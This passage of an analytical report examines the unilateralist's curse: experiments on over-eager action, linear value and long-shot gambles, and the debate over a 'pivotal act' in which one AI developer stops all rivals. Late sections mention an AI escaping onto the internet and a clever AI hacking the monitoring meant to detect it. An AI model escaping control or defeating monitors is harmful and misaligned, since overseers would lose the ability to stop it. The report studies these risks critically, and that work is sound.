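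Communication is a more reliable remedy in these models, but it means no longer correcting alone. Duggan and Martinelli cite an argument by Coughlan that when each juror has only a yes-or-no impression, a single non-binding straw vote can share everything the jurors know. If the 15 scientists held such a vote first, they would all see the count and agree on what to do, so it would no longer matter that each could publish alone. In Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), honest voting can be an equilibrium, and a unanimity rule then makes fewer errors than any alternative. Duggan and Martinelli point out that a limited discussion conveys less when the evidence behind opinions varies by many degrees in strength, which is also when a threshold is most useful.

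### What people do in experiments

These results concern ideal reasoners. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, studied real people in situations where everyone who can impose an event shares a goal but has different information about whether the event would serve it. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants in total, and three supplemental studies with another 847. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges considered written scenarios, while in others members of the public played economic games. Lewis and colleagues give the real example of a team that synthesised and published the genome of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, when other researchers might have refrained because of the biosecurity risk.

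They found that people balance two tendencies, but not optimally. People often impose an event when their own information suggests it is only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. This behaviour, which is naive in the models' sense, makes people impose events too often. But people also dislike being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, so they sometimes decline to impose an event that looks desirable. The first tendency is usually stronger, so the curse appears in practice as well as in theory.

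*Unilateralist*, a 2025 computer model by Baldava, reconstructs one of the economic games. One of two boxes, A or B, contains a reward. The group opens box A unless at least one member chooses to impose box B. Each member privately receives a signal pointing to one of the boxes, with a stated strength between 51 and 100, the percentage chance that the signal is right. Members commit in advance to how strong a signal for box B must be for them to impose that box.

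The best threshold rises with the size of the group, from about 75 for three people to about 98 for a hundred. Baldava fitted the model's behaviour to Lewis and colleagues' data, and in this fit the average threshold rises only from 75.8 to about 78 over the same range. So people in the smallest groups are close to the right level of caution, but they barely adjust as the group grows. If all hundred members used a threshold of 78 when the reward was in box A, at least one of them would wrongly impose box B about 99% of the time. With a threshold of 98, this would happen only a few per cent of the time.

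The signals in this game are as helpful to a careful player as evidence could be. They come in fine degrees, their stated strength is accurate, and the strongest are certain to be right. Players also set their thresholds before seeing a signal, so excitement about a promising one can't sway them. They still fail to adjust, apparently because they don't realise how much it matters that many others can act.

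The dislike of sole responsibility affects people most when few of them can impose the event and they know the stakes are high. Lewis and colleagues find that it then reduces excess action. In Baldava's fit, raising the reward from one cent to one dollar adds 4.4 points to the average threshold, although the best threshold doesn't depend on the size of the reward. For three people, the average threshold at one dollar is about 80, which is slightly more cautious than the best threshold.

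This tendency might restrain developers of the most powerful AI systems more than it restrains most people, because there are few of them and they know the stakes are high. But it is a response to possible blame, so it produces the right amount of caution only by luck. It could also weaken inside a company, where a board, a chief executive and a safety team share a decision and none of them has to feel solely responsible. A developer that expects a rival to take the same step soon may not feel solely responsible either.

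### Whether experience helps

People might learn to correct for the curse if they met it often enough. There is little direct evidence on this, but economists have spent decades studying the winner's curse, which calls for the same reasoning. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) reviews the laboratory evidence. Bidders still overpay when they have public information about the item, when the stakes are high, and when they have moderate experience. The overpaying fades only among bidders with a great deal of experience in the laboratory.

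The takeover game, another experiment that Cohen and Li discuss, isolates the mistake. A buyer makes one offer for a company whose value only the seller knows. The company is worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller. Suppose its value to the seller is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A buyer who offers 60 loses 15 on an average purchase, even though the average company is worth 75 to the buyer. This is because only sellers whose companies are worth less than 60 to them will accept, and those companies are worth 30 on average to their sellers and 45 to the buyer. Participants playing the buyer bid far too much because they overlook what the seller's acceptance reveals about the company's value.

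General optimism can't be the whole explanation. The economists Holt and Sherman found that changing the range of possible values could lead buyers to bid too little as well as too much. Other recent experiments trace much of the winner's curse to a failure of contingent thinking, the ability to reason about what would be true if a certain event happened. In one, participants knew that their computer opponents copied the participants' own past bids, and the results counted against the idea that bidders simply hold false beliefs about one another. An actor in a unilateralist situation needs the same ability to ask what would be true if nobody else acted.

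Professional experience may not carry over to a new setting. Managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better than students in a laboratory experiment. Cohen and Li think it plausible that the managers relied on rules of thumb in their trade and failed to apply them in the experiment. The researchers who ran it concluded in 1989 that the winner's curse is probably strongest when a market is just starting, or when participants come and go too quickly to learn from experience.

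*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites more encouraging evidence from outside the laboratory, a 2003 study of federal auctions in which firms' bidding was impressively rational. It also cites a jury experiment from 2000 in which individuals responded to the strategic effect of a unanimity rule, although the theory predicted the decisions of whole juries less well. Some people can evidently reason about their own choice being decisive, at least when the situation is simple or they have had a lot of practice.

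A firm that bids regularly learns what its purchases were worth. It loses money when it overbids, and it can hire people to study the losses. A developer considering a drastic step for the first time has no such record. Cohen and Li observe that many decisions in which this mistake matters happen only once, such as buying a particular company or choosing whether to settle a lawsuit or go to trial. Armstrong adds that, with new technologies and extreme risks, disasters are too rare to learn from. Developers release ordinary models often and can learn from the results, but the example of the construction managers suggests that those lessons may not transfer to a different kind of decision.

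Unlike a participant in an experiment, an organisation can do the calculation on paper. It could estimate how many others could take the step and how closely their errors resemble its own, then set a threshold before it looks at the case for acting. The hardest quantity to estimate is how careful the others are. The threshold of 1.13 for five actors assumes that all of them use it. The experiments suggest that most people correct far too little, so a careful developer may well be acting among naive ones.

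A careful developer should be far more cautious when its rivals are naive. A naive rival holds back only if its estimate is negative, while a careful one holds back at any estimate below 1.13, so a naive rival's restraint is stronger evidence against acting. A single careful developer among four naive ones should therefore act only on an estimate above 3, so it should almost never act. Even this would achieve little. If one of five naive developers resolves never to take a step worth −1, the chance that someone takes it falls only from 57.8% to 49.9%.

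## How linear value makes a long-shot gamble look decisive

A higher threshold for acting helps protect against estimation errors, but it can't resolve a disagreement about values. On the linear view, even a tiny chance of an enormous future can be worth more than a guaranteed very good one.

### How a wonderful future comes to count for almost nothing

Linear value makes a long-shot gamble look decisive because the universe is so large. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make this argument in *No Easy Eutopia*, their essay for Forethought's series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025). A civilisation that starts from Earth could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value is linear in resources, the last of those galaxies can add as much value as the first. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value,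 assuming that nobody else put the other galaxies to very good use.

Common-sense utopia never leaves the solar system, so on the linear view it is worth even less than the society that fills the Milky Way, whose value is only 0.00000000005. Forethought compares a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. A near-best future has at least 90% of the best feasible value, so the gamble is worth at least 0.00001 × 0.9 = 0.000009. That is about 180,000 times the value of even the Milky Way society, although the gamble ends in extinction 99,999 times out of 100,000. Forethought's illustration gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001, which is generous by this standard.

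Philosophers call this feature *fanaticism*. A view is fanatical if, for any guaranteed option and any chance of winning, however small, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Physics limits the prizes humanity could win, so a developer with linear value would still reject some gambles. But when the alternative is a society that fills one galaxy, the lowest chance of winning the developer would accept is about one in 20 billion, far below any probability a person could estimate.

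Forethought expects the best uses of resources to create far more value than typical ones, so even a happy civilisation spread across the whole universe could miss most of the value that was possible. In one of its simple models, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, which might include happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future that scores 0.5 out of 1 on each of five factors has a value of 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. On a bounded view, a civilisation can make up for this loss by being large, because it can still come close to the ceiling, but on a linear view it can't.

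Many people will take all this as a reason to reject linear value. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) appeals to the intuitive judgment that no future is so good that we should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This judgment follows if value has a low enough upper limit.

A ceiling on value doesn't always restrain a developer, though. Suppose it applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of alien civilisations. Humanity can then change the total only slightly, and the value curve is almost straight over such a short stretch. Someone with this view would treat humanity's gains almost as a person with linear value does. The ceiling restrains a developer only if it is low and applies to the difference that humanity makes.

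A developer could also be unsure which view is right. Forethought illustrates this with two options. The safe one offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one offers a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible dystopia. If the near-best future counts as 1 and the dystopia as −1, the safe option is worth 0.05 on the linear view and the ambitious one 0.6. On the bounded view, they are worth 0.77 and 0.6. Forethought then divides its confidence equally between these two views and a third, on which good is bounded but bad is not. Some methods of combining the views favour the safe option, one of them overwhelmingly, while another strongly favours the ambitious one. Two developers with the same doubts about ethics could therefore make opposite choices in good faith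 because they combined the views differently.

### Five developers and a one-in-two-hundred chance

An example made up for this report connects linear value to the unilateralist's curse. Five developers can each take a gamble on behalf of everyone. The gamble leads to the best feasible future, worth 1, with probability *p*, and otherwise to extinction, worth 0. If nobody gambles, the world gets a decent future worth *s*. The gamble's expected value is *p*, so a developer that goes by expected value takes it if its estimate of *p* is higher than *s*.

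The true value of *p* is 0.5%, or one in two hundred, but the developers don't know this. People who misjudge a very small probability tend to be wrong by some factor, such as two or ten, rather than by a fixed number of percentage points. The usual scale for such errors is *log-odds*. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and no error on this scale can produce a probability below zero or above 100%.

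Suppose the developers' errors in log-odds are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About two-thirds of their estimates will then lie between roughly 0.2% and 1.3%, which would be impressive accuracy about something that has never happened.

On a nearly linear view, the decent future might be worth 0.01, which makes the gamble worth half as much as the safe path. But the threshold of 1% is only 0.7 standard deviations above the truth, so a single developer's estimate crosses it by mistake 24% of the time. By the earlier formula, at least one of five developers makes this mistake 75% of the time. On a strongly concave view, the decent future might be worth 0.9. The threshold of 90% is then 7.5 standard deviations above the truth, and the chance that any of the five crosses it is less than one in a trillion.

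| Value of the decent future | One developer gambles | At least one of five gambles | At least one of five, with errors twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (nearly linear) | 24% | 75% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 8% | 34% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 27% |
| 0.9 (strongly concave) | practically never | practically never | 0.05% |

The last column is probably more realistic. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a study of when rival states would rationally pause, collects estimates from surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often about 5%, while between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe such as the permanent loss of human control. These figures describe somewhat different outcomes, so they can't be combined exactly. But if half of a group puts a probability above 5% and 38% put it above 10%, a bell curve fitted to their log-odds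 has a standard deviation of about 2.4. Some of that spread may reflect how people understood the questions, but a standard deviation of 1 still looks optimistic.

### Whether linear value makes the bias worse

All the developers make estimation errors of the same size, so the example doesn't show that people with linear value are worse at estimating. The results differ because the same gamble falls just short of the threshold for developers with linear value and very far short of the threshold for those with concave value. A fair comparison needs two gambles that are equally far below their thresholds. For the developers with concave value, who require a 90% chance of success, the matching gamble has an 82% chance. Its odds are again about half of what the developers require, and at least one of the five takes it 75% of the time. Linear value therefore adds nothing to the curse, if the curse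 is measured by how often a group misjudges a gamble that is slightly too poor.

Humanity dies out 18% of the time when a developer with concave value makes this mistake, and 99.5% of the time when a developer with linear value makes the equivalent one. Linear value sets the threshold for an acceptable gamble so low that almost every gamble near it fails, including those that a perfectly informed developer would take.

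Evidence is also much scarcer near a 1% threshold. In a hundred comparable gambles, a success rate of 82% would produce about 82 successes and a rate of 90% about 90, which is an informative difference. At a rate of either 0.5% or 1%, the most likely result is one success or none. Telling those two rates apart with any confidence would take well over a thousand cases, and nobody has a record of even one. Developers working near a 1% threshold are therefore likely to make larger errors than those working near 90%. This links linear value indirectly to the curse, through the size of the errors and not their direction.

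The size of the loss also depends on how someone values the possible futures. For the developer with linear value, a mistaken gamble reduces the world's expected value from 0.01 to 0.005. That is half the value of the safe path, but a small loss on a scale where the best future is worth 1. For someone who values the decent future at 0.9, expected value falls from 0.9 to 0.005, a loss of more than 99%. The people with the most to lose have no part in the decision, and whether anyone may impose their own attitude to risk on others is a separate ethical question.

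### The most linear developer decides

Real developers are unlikely to share a single value for *s*. Suppose one of the five values the decent future at 0.01, the other four value it at 0.9, and all of them know that the true chance of success is 2%. The developer with linear value takes the gamble because its expected value is 0.02, twice that of the decent future. The other four would hold back at any chance below 90%.

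In a mixed group, the member with the lowest threshold sets the threshold for everyone. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) finds a similar effect in a model of decisions inside organisations. It holds each member's attitude to risk fixed and compares two rules for accepting a bet. Under unanimity every member must agree, while under polyarchy one approval is enough. The same group considering the same bet is much more risk-averse under unanimity. A unilateralist situation in which anyone can act works like polyarchy, although nobody chose that rule.

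Having only one developer with linear value reduces the number of honest mistakes. At a true chance of 0.5%, the mixed group gambles 24% of the time, compared with 75% for five developers who all have the 1% threshold, because only one of its members is ever close to gambling. But that member also has less opportunity to correct itself, because the correction for the curse depends on treating the restraint of others as evidence. Among five developers with the 1% threshold, the other four are about a hundred times as likely to all hold back when the true chance is 0.5% as when it is 2%, so their restraint is strong evidence for the lower figure. Developers with a 90% threshold almost always hold back in both cases. Their restraint gives the remaining developer no reason to lower its estimate, so even if it reasoned perfectly about being decisive, it would apply no correction.

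Selection may also begin before anyone has the power to act, because people who think a vast future justifies large risks have more reason to build the technology that might produce it. The developers in a position to gamble would then value the future more linearly than the public does, and would also be more optimistic. This is a conjecture, since none of these works measures how developers value the future.

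### Overestimating the prize

So far the developers have been wrong only about the chance of success. With linear value they also need to know how much better the best future is than a decent one, and they can easily be wrong about that too.

When someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, that option tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if no estimate is biased, because an option is more likely to come top if its estimate is too high (Smith and Winkler, 2006, *The Optimizer's Curse*). If three options are all worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. With 30 such options, it will average about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

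The disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly the best, but it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) corrects an error in their simulation. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the right option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as originally published. When the values are two standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is 0.21.

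The unilateralist's curse follows from the same mathematics, except that several actors judge one option instead of one person judging several. A developer that searches for the most valuable thing it could do with a powerful system is exposed to both problems. If each of five developers compares ten drastic plans, all equally good in reality, the plan that looks best has the highest of 50 estimates, and that estimate will on average be more than two standard deviations too high.

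Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a judgment of how valuable such options usually are, made before looking at the details of this one. The less reliable the estimate, the further it moves towards the prior. Suppose the options in some field have an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A bold project has an estimated value of 10, with a typical error of 3, and a modest project has an estimated value of 2, with a typical error of 0.5. After the adjustment, the bold project is worth 1.0 and the modest one 1.6. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains how a large but noisy estimate can lose to a smaller, more accurate one.

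The right prior is hard to find. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, credits Smith and Winkler with the term and notes that they use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior from a batch of similar options. This suits a company that has assessed many projects or a charity that has assessed many programmes. A developer considering an unprecedented step has no such batch and must choose its prior by judgment, which brings back much of the room for error.

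Suppose five developers each estimate how many times as valuable the best future is as a decent one. The natural logarithms of their estimates have a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 7.4 of the truth. The highest estimate is typically about ten times too high. If the true ratio is 100, some developer will probably believe it is about 1,000, and will accept a 0.1% chance of success when the minimum should be 1%.

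A developer that treats value as bounded can overestimate the prize with little effect on its decision. On the bounded curve used earlier, mistaking a future 100 times as large for one 1,000 times as large lowers the required chance of success only from 80.2% to 80.0%. The developer can still misjudge its actual chance of success.

With linear value, errors in the estimated chance of success and the estimated upside multiply. If the natural logs of these estimates have standard deviations of 1 and 2, the log of their product has a standard deviation of about 2.2. At least one of five developers then takes a gamble worth half as much as the safe path in 91% of cases, and a gamble worth a hundredth as much in about 9%. If the only errors were in the chance, at least one developer would take the second gamble in about one in 90,000 cases.

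Shrinking the estimate helps less than one might expect. Suppose the developer that believes the best future to be 1,000 times as valuable has a prior centred on 10, and that the prior is as uncertain as the estimate. The adjusted figure is 100, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. But 100 is the median, and expected value depends on the mean, which is about 270 because there is a small chance that the upside really is in the thousands. Uncertainty about the size of the upside therefore gives a developer with linear value a reason to gamble, and its decision comes to depend on the most extreme possibilities, which it knows least about.

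### Why linear value can also favour patience

In the example, a world that takes the safe path gets the decent future, worth *s*, and has no later chance at the best one. A real decent future might leave that chance open, and linear value can then favor extreme caution.

Suppose a safe and flourishing society would have a 10% chance of eventually reaching the best feasible future. The safe path is then worth at least 0.1 on the linear view, even if the decent future counts for nothing in itself. A gamble with a 0.5% chance of success looks far worse, and five developers with errors of the original size would take it only about one time in 200. Extinction is worst for someone with linear value, because they stand to lose the largest possible future.

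On this view, waiting also loses little value. If the resources at stake last for a billion years, a delay of a thousand years loses about a millionth of their value, so waiting is worthwhile for even a slightly better chance of using them well. *Beyond Existential Risk* cites Bostrom's 2003 argument that utilitarians who add up welfare without aversion to risk should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". The essay disputes that this should be the only priority, but it also recommends postponing some irreversible decisions, for instance by slowing AI development or temporarily banning space settlement.

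Linear value therefore leads to a desperate gamble only if the developer also believes that the opportunity is about to disappear. It may think that a decent future would become permanent and never improve, or that a more careless rival will soon ruin everything. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes the first possibility seriously, and says that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become fixed this century. But these beliefs are also estimates. If the five developers disagree about how long the opportunity will last, the one that expects it to end soonest will be the most ready to act, and its estimate is the most likely to be too pessimistic.

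### Accepting the gamble

Some people accept what linear value implies. A well-known example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In a 2022 interview on Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risk to social welfare. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing double or nothing.

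Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so on the linear view one should always play again. After ten rounds, the player has a 1 in 840 chance of having 1,024 Earths and otherwise has none. The expected number is 1.22, slightly better than keeping the original Earth. Cowen objected that anyone who kept playing would almost certainly end with nothing. Bankman-Fried had first asked to assume that the two Earths could not affect each other. He replied that the player might instead end up with an enormously valuable existence.

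In March 2024 federal judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers. Fortune (2024) reports that Kaplan cited a similar remark about a coin flip that would either destroy the world or make it twice as good, and saw the willingness to take such a bet as a sign of danger. But Kaplan also rejected the defence's claim of altruistic motives. According to Axios' *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* (2024), he said that Bankman-Fried regretted making a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught. The case shows that a person with billions of dollars at his disposal could defend linear value in public without embarrassment, but not that the view caused the fraud, since people commit fraud for many reasons.

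Philosophers who accept linear value usually do so because the alternatives also have serious problems. If total value has a ceiling, the right choice today can depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens have fared, which seems irrelevant. A ceiling on the difference humanity makes avoids this, but it can rank one option above another that is at least as likely to bring the universe up to any given level of value.

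A limit on value is even harder to defend for bad outcomes. *Beyond Existential Risk* finds a lower limit very implausible, since a future full of suffering would seem about ten times worse with ten times as many victims. But if value has an upper limit and no lower one, the risk of a very bad future can outweigh any chance of a good one. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so on this view a chance of little more than one in 10²² that they all become places of torment would be enough to make humanity's survival bad on balance. A developer who held this view would be far more alarming than one with linear value.

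Accepting linear value raises another problem, because the expected value of the future may not exist, as Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*. In one of Wilkinson's models, civilisation spreads to clusters of planets so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach the others. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and life in them may on average be good or bad. Enormous totals of good or bad are unlikely, but their probability falls so slowly as they grow that the good possibilities contribute plus infinity to the expected value and the bad ones minus infinity, which leaves the sum undefined. If this model has any chance of being right, every available option has an undefined expected value, and ordinary expected value theory can't rank any option above another.

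A developer in that position couldn't say that linear value required the gamble, because the calculation would have no result. Wilkinson proposes a stronger theory of choice that can compare such options while staying risk-neutral, rather than concluding that people must become risk-averse. In practice, for the five developers, a verdict in favour of a long shot depends on how one treats extremely improbable outcomes, so it is less secure than the simple multiplication makes it look.

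### Gambling for people who are alive now

The case for gambling remains even if we care only about people now alive and leave the 20 billion galaxies out of the calculation. In Bostrom's simplest model, a successful launch makes people's remaining lives 35 times as long, so launching is the better choice at any chance of success above about 3%. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Humanity has no safe option either, because everyone alive today will die if nothing changes.

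Moderately concave preferences don't change this much. Bostrom uses a typical curvature from health economics, under which a life 35 times as long is about 14 times as good. In the simplest model, this raises the required chance of success from about 3% to about 7%, so a person with these preferences would still accept a 93% risk of death. As with the square-root view of the future, a curve that keeps rising does little to rule out long-shot gambles when the payoff is very large.

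Bostrom considers the view that a life is complete at about 70 years and that further years add little. Anyone who held this view would launch considerably later, because launching would put much at risk for the young while offering little to the old. Bostrom rejects the view because he suspects that people undervalue a longer life by associating old age with illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

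The size of the benefit matters much less to Bostrom's analysis of when to launch superintelligence than to his analysis of whether to launch it. Making life after superintelligence 10,000 times better instead of a few times better hardly changes the best date, because the same benefit is at stake whether one launches now or later. The best date depends instead on the chance of living to receive that benefit. Waiting gives safety research time to reduce the risk of disaster, but people die of other causes in the meantime. Unless the initial risk is very high and progress on safety is slow, the best delay is usually less than ten years. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it.

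The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI development, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that the models don't by themselves imply any particular policy. In his preface to an online version, he adds that a full judgment would have to include factors he left out, including the interests of future generations.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to when a pause ends. Five developers could all accept Bostrom's reasoning and intend to pause, yet disagree about how risky their systems are and how fast that risk is falling. The pause ends for everybody when the first of them decides it has lasted long enough. If their judgments of the right date have independent errors with a standard deviation of two years, the earliest of the five will on average be about 2.3 years too soon, which could cancel the entire pause Bostrom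 recommends.

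## The pivotal act: the argument for one developer acting for all

A developer that expects waiting to end in disaster has a reason to act alone. Some people who fear advanced AI have argued for a pivotal act, in which whoever first builds a powerful enough system uses it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. One developer would decide for everyone, often against its rivals' wishes, and the act's defenders think that anything less would fail.

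### What the term means

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the term around 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The article calls this a guarded term, meaning one that people should take special care not to stretch, because researchers could otherwise claim that almost any work was pivotal. Someone studying how robotic cars put truck drivers out of work might argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile to each other, and hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each step is possible, but the study would be one small influence among very many.

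The article compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for catastrophic. Dealing goes on until an ace turns up. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, while one that raises it from 10% to 90% is pivotal. By this standard, curing cancer isn't a pivotal act, because it doesn't change the deck. Copying fifty researchers into software and running them at 10,000 times normal speed would be one, because each could do 10,000 years of work on AI safety in a single calendar year.

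This definition doesn't require force, secrecy or a lone actor. Arbital lists making people much more intelligent as a possible pivotal act, and treats a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case. But most of the argument has been about another item on the list, preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising.

"Pivotal" at first covered catastrophes as well as successes, but by late 2021 researchers used it only for good events. The term then spread to people who had never seen the definition. The online post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* suggests that most of them picked it up from context, especially after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. Some began to use it for anything that would delay advanced AI by a few years, although a delay counts under the original definition only if somebody can turn the extra time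 into lasting safety. Others took it to mean one developer forcibly shutting down all the rest, which is the meaning that matters for the unilateralist's curse.

Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, and that it slightly overstates how drastic the act would need to be. He chose it because he thinks people can't respectably discuss any of the real candidates. Other versions involve sabotaging rivals' computers or threatening rivals until they stop.

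### The argument, step by step

Yudkowsky set out the argument in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do anything a human mind can. An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. Earlier that year, the researcher Andrew Critch had criticised plans for pivotal acts in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022), and he later answered Yudkowsky's essay in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022). Critch accepts more of the argument than his criticism might suggest.

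The argument begins with the claim that a single unaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe. Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky argues that the first serious failure with a system much smarter than people would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully.

Yudkowsky next claims that rivals will soon catch up. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the leaders hold back, they only gain time, because chips spread and algorithms improve until weaker groups can build equally dangerous AI. Holding back would work permanently only if hardware and software stopped improving everywhere.

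Critch largely agrees with this too. In the version he had heard from dozens of people, disaster follows if the first group to build safe AGI allows other projects to continue. Critch would instead say that it follows if "the world allows" them to continue. Governments, courts and other companies can also stop a project, so the first group isn't the only one that could prevent the disaster.

The third claim is that no weak and safe act would be enough. Yudkowsky says that a sponge is safe, but building one doesn't stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later. An AI that improved public debate wouldn't stop that company either. If a weak act were enough, people could carry it out today without waiting for powerful AI. So the developer needs a system strong enough to stop everyone else, and a system that strong could also kill everyone if its makers made a mistake.

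Critch calls this an important insight. He argues that if no sufficiently powerful act can be safe, that is a reason for no single actor to attempt one. Yudkowsky concludes that somebody must attempt one anyway, since the alternative is to wait for a less careful developer.

Critch objects mainly to this last step. A developer with AGI doesn't have to use it against its rivals. Long before it builds AGI, it will probably have built other systems with surprising abilities, and it can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. The developer would supply evidence and advice, but it wouldn't have to do all the work or make all the judgments.

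Critch thinks humanity should develop the means to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI has escaped onto the internet, but objects to AI developers being the ones who plan and build them.

Whether outsiders would respond in time is harder to say. Readers of Critch's first post compared AI with gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new and sometimes more dangerous abilities to study them. One pointed out that this research has no giant economic incentive behind it, which suggests that AI would be harder to restrict. Another reported that some people had thought of campaigning for a ban on such research as practice for a ban on dangerous AI. The same reader treated whether regulation is possible as a separate question from whether planning a pivotal act does harm, so Critch could be too hopeful about regulation and still be right about the harm.

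### What the intention does to staff and rivals

According to Critch, a plan for a pivotal act does harm long before anybody carries it out. The developer must hire people who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, so other institutions become reluctant to work with it. As the team grows, its members know one another less well, and anyone who doubts the plan may look like a potential traitor. If the team gets a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use the system before competitors can shut the project down.

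Critch adds that such employees would worry their own chief executive, because people willing to break property law and cross national borders for the greater good might also turn on the company. One might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company to serve a different idea of the greater good.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, this increases the number of actors. If each of five developers employs two people who could launch the system alone and feel entitled to do so, there are ten actors instead of five. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them takes a step worth −1 rises from 57.8% to 82.2%.

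The plan also affects rivals, who will probably hear about it because staff move between companies. Critch expects them to fear for their property and even their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware might go wrong. They may also fear that the developer will destroy the world by mistake. Either fear gives them a reason to hurry and carry out their own pivotal act first.

A calculation shows how this could happen among people who all mean well. Suppose a developer thinks that its own act has a 51% chance of ending well, and that waiting has a 60% chance. It waits, but then learns that a rival is planning an act. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival will go ahead, and only a 20% chance that the rival's act would end well. Waiting now has a 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% chance of ending well, so the developer should act first, even though its opinion of its own system hasn't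 changed. If the rival makes the same calculation, both developers have a reason to hurry, though each would otherwise have waited.

Governments could react similarly. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* warns that a state that expects a rival to dominate it after AGI may decide that crippling the rival's AI projects is its safest remaining option. That state would have little reason to care whether the developer it attacked had good intentions.

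A developer could try to avoid these reactions by keeping its plan secret, but then it couldn't ask other developers whether the act was wise. In the models of the curse, sharing evidence is the most reliable remedy. Critch's account of the harm is a prediction. In 2022 he wrote that successful developers such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't appear to hold the pivotal-act philosophy, so there was no open example to study.

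### Pivotal processes

Critch still thinks humanity needs to change course, but he proposes a pivotal process, in which many institutions each carry out part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and devices around the world physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed the devices and installed them in different countries.

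Critch argues that a process is safer than a pivotal act because it doesn't change the whole world at once. He also thinks it is more practical, because no single group alarms others by planning to transform the world. But he doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the example sounds gentler only because it is vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence would be used on countries that refused. He had talked about destroying GPUs to be frank that such plans are frightening. He said nobody could tell whether this plan was less frightening until Critch gave more detail.

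Other commenters argued that a monitoring system able to recognise a rogue AI would probably have to be so complex that a clever AI could hack it. They also said it might raise false alarms. If a system based in the United States wrongly detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, it might have to strike that country.

The curse comes from letting one actor's judgment decide, and a process can avoid that even if, as Yudkowsky rightly says, it involves as much force as an act. It can do so without giving every participant a veto. Suppose five governments share the work, at least four must take part to complete it, and their errors are independent and as large as before. A harmful plan worth −1 goes ahead only if at least four governments wrongly approve it, which happens about 0.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% if any one could act alone. A useful plan worth +1 goes ahead 82% of the time, compared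 with 42% if all five had to agree.

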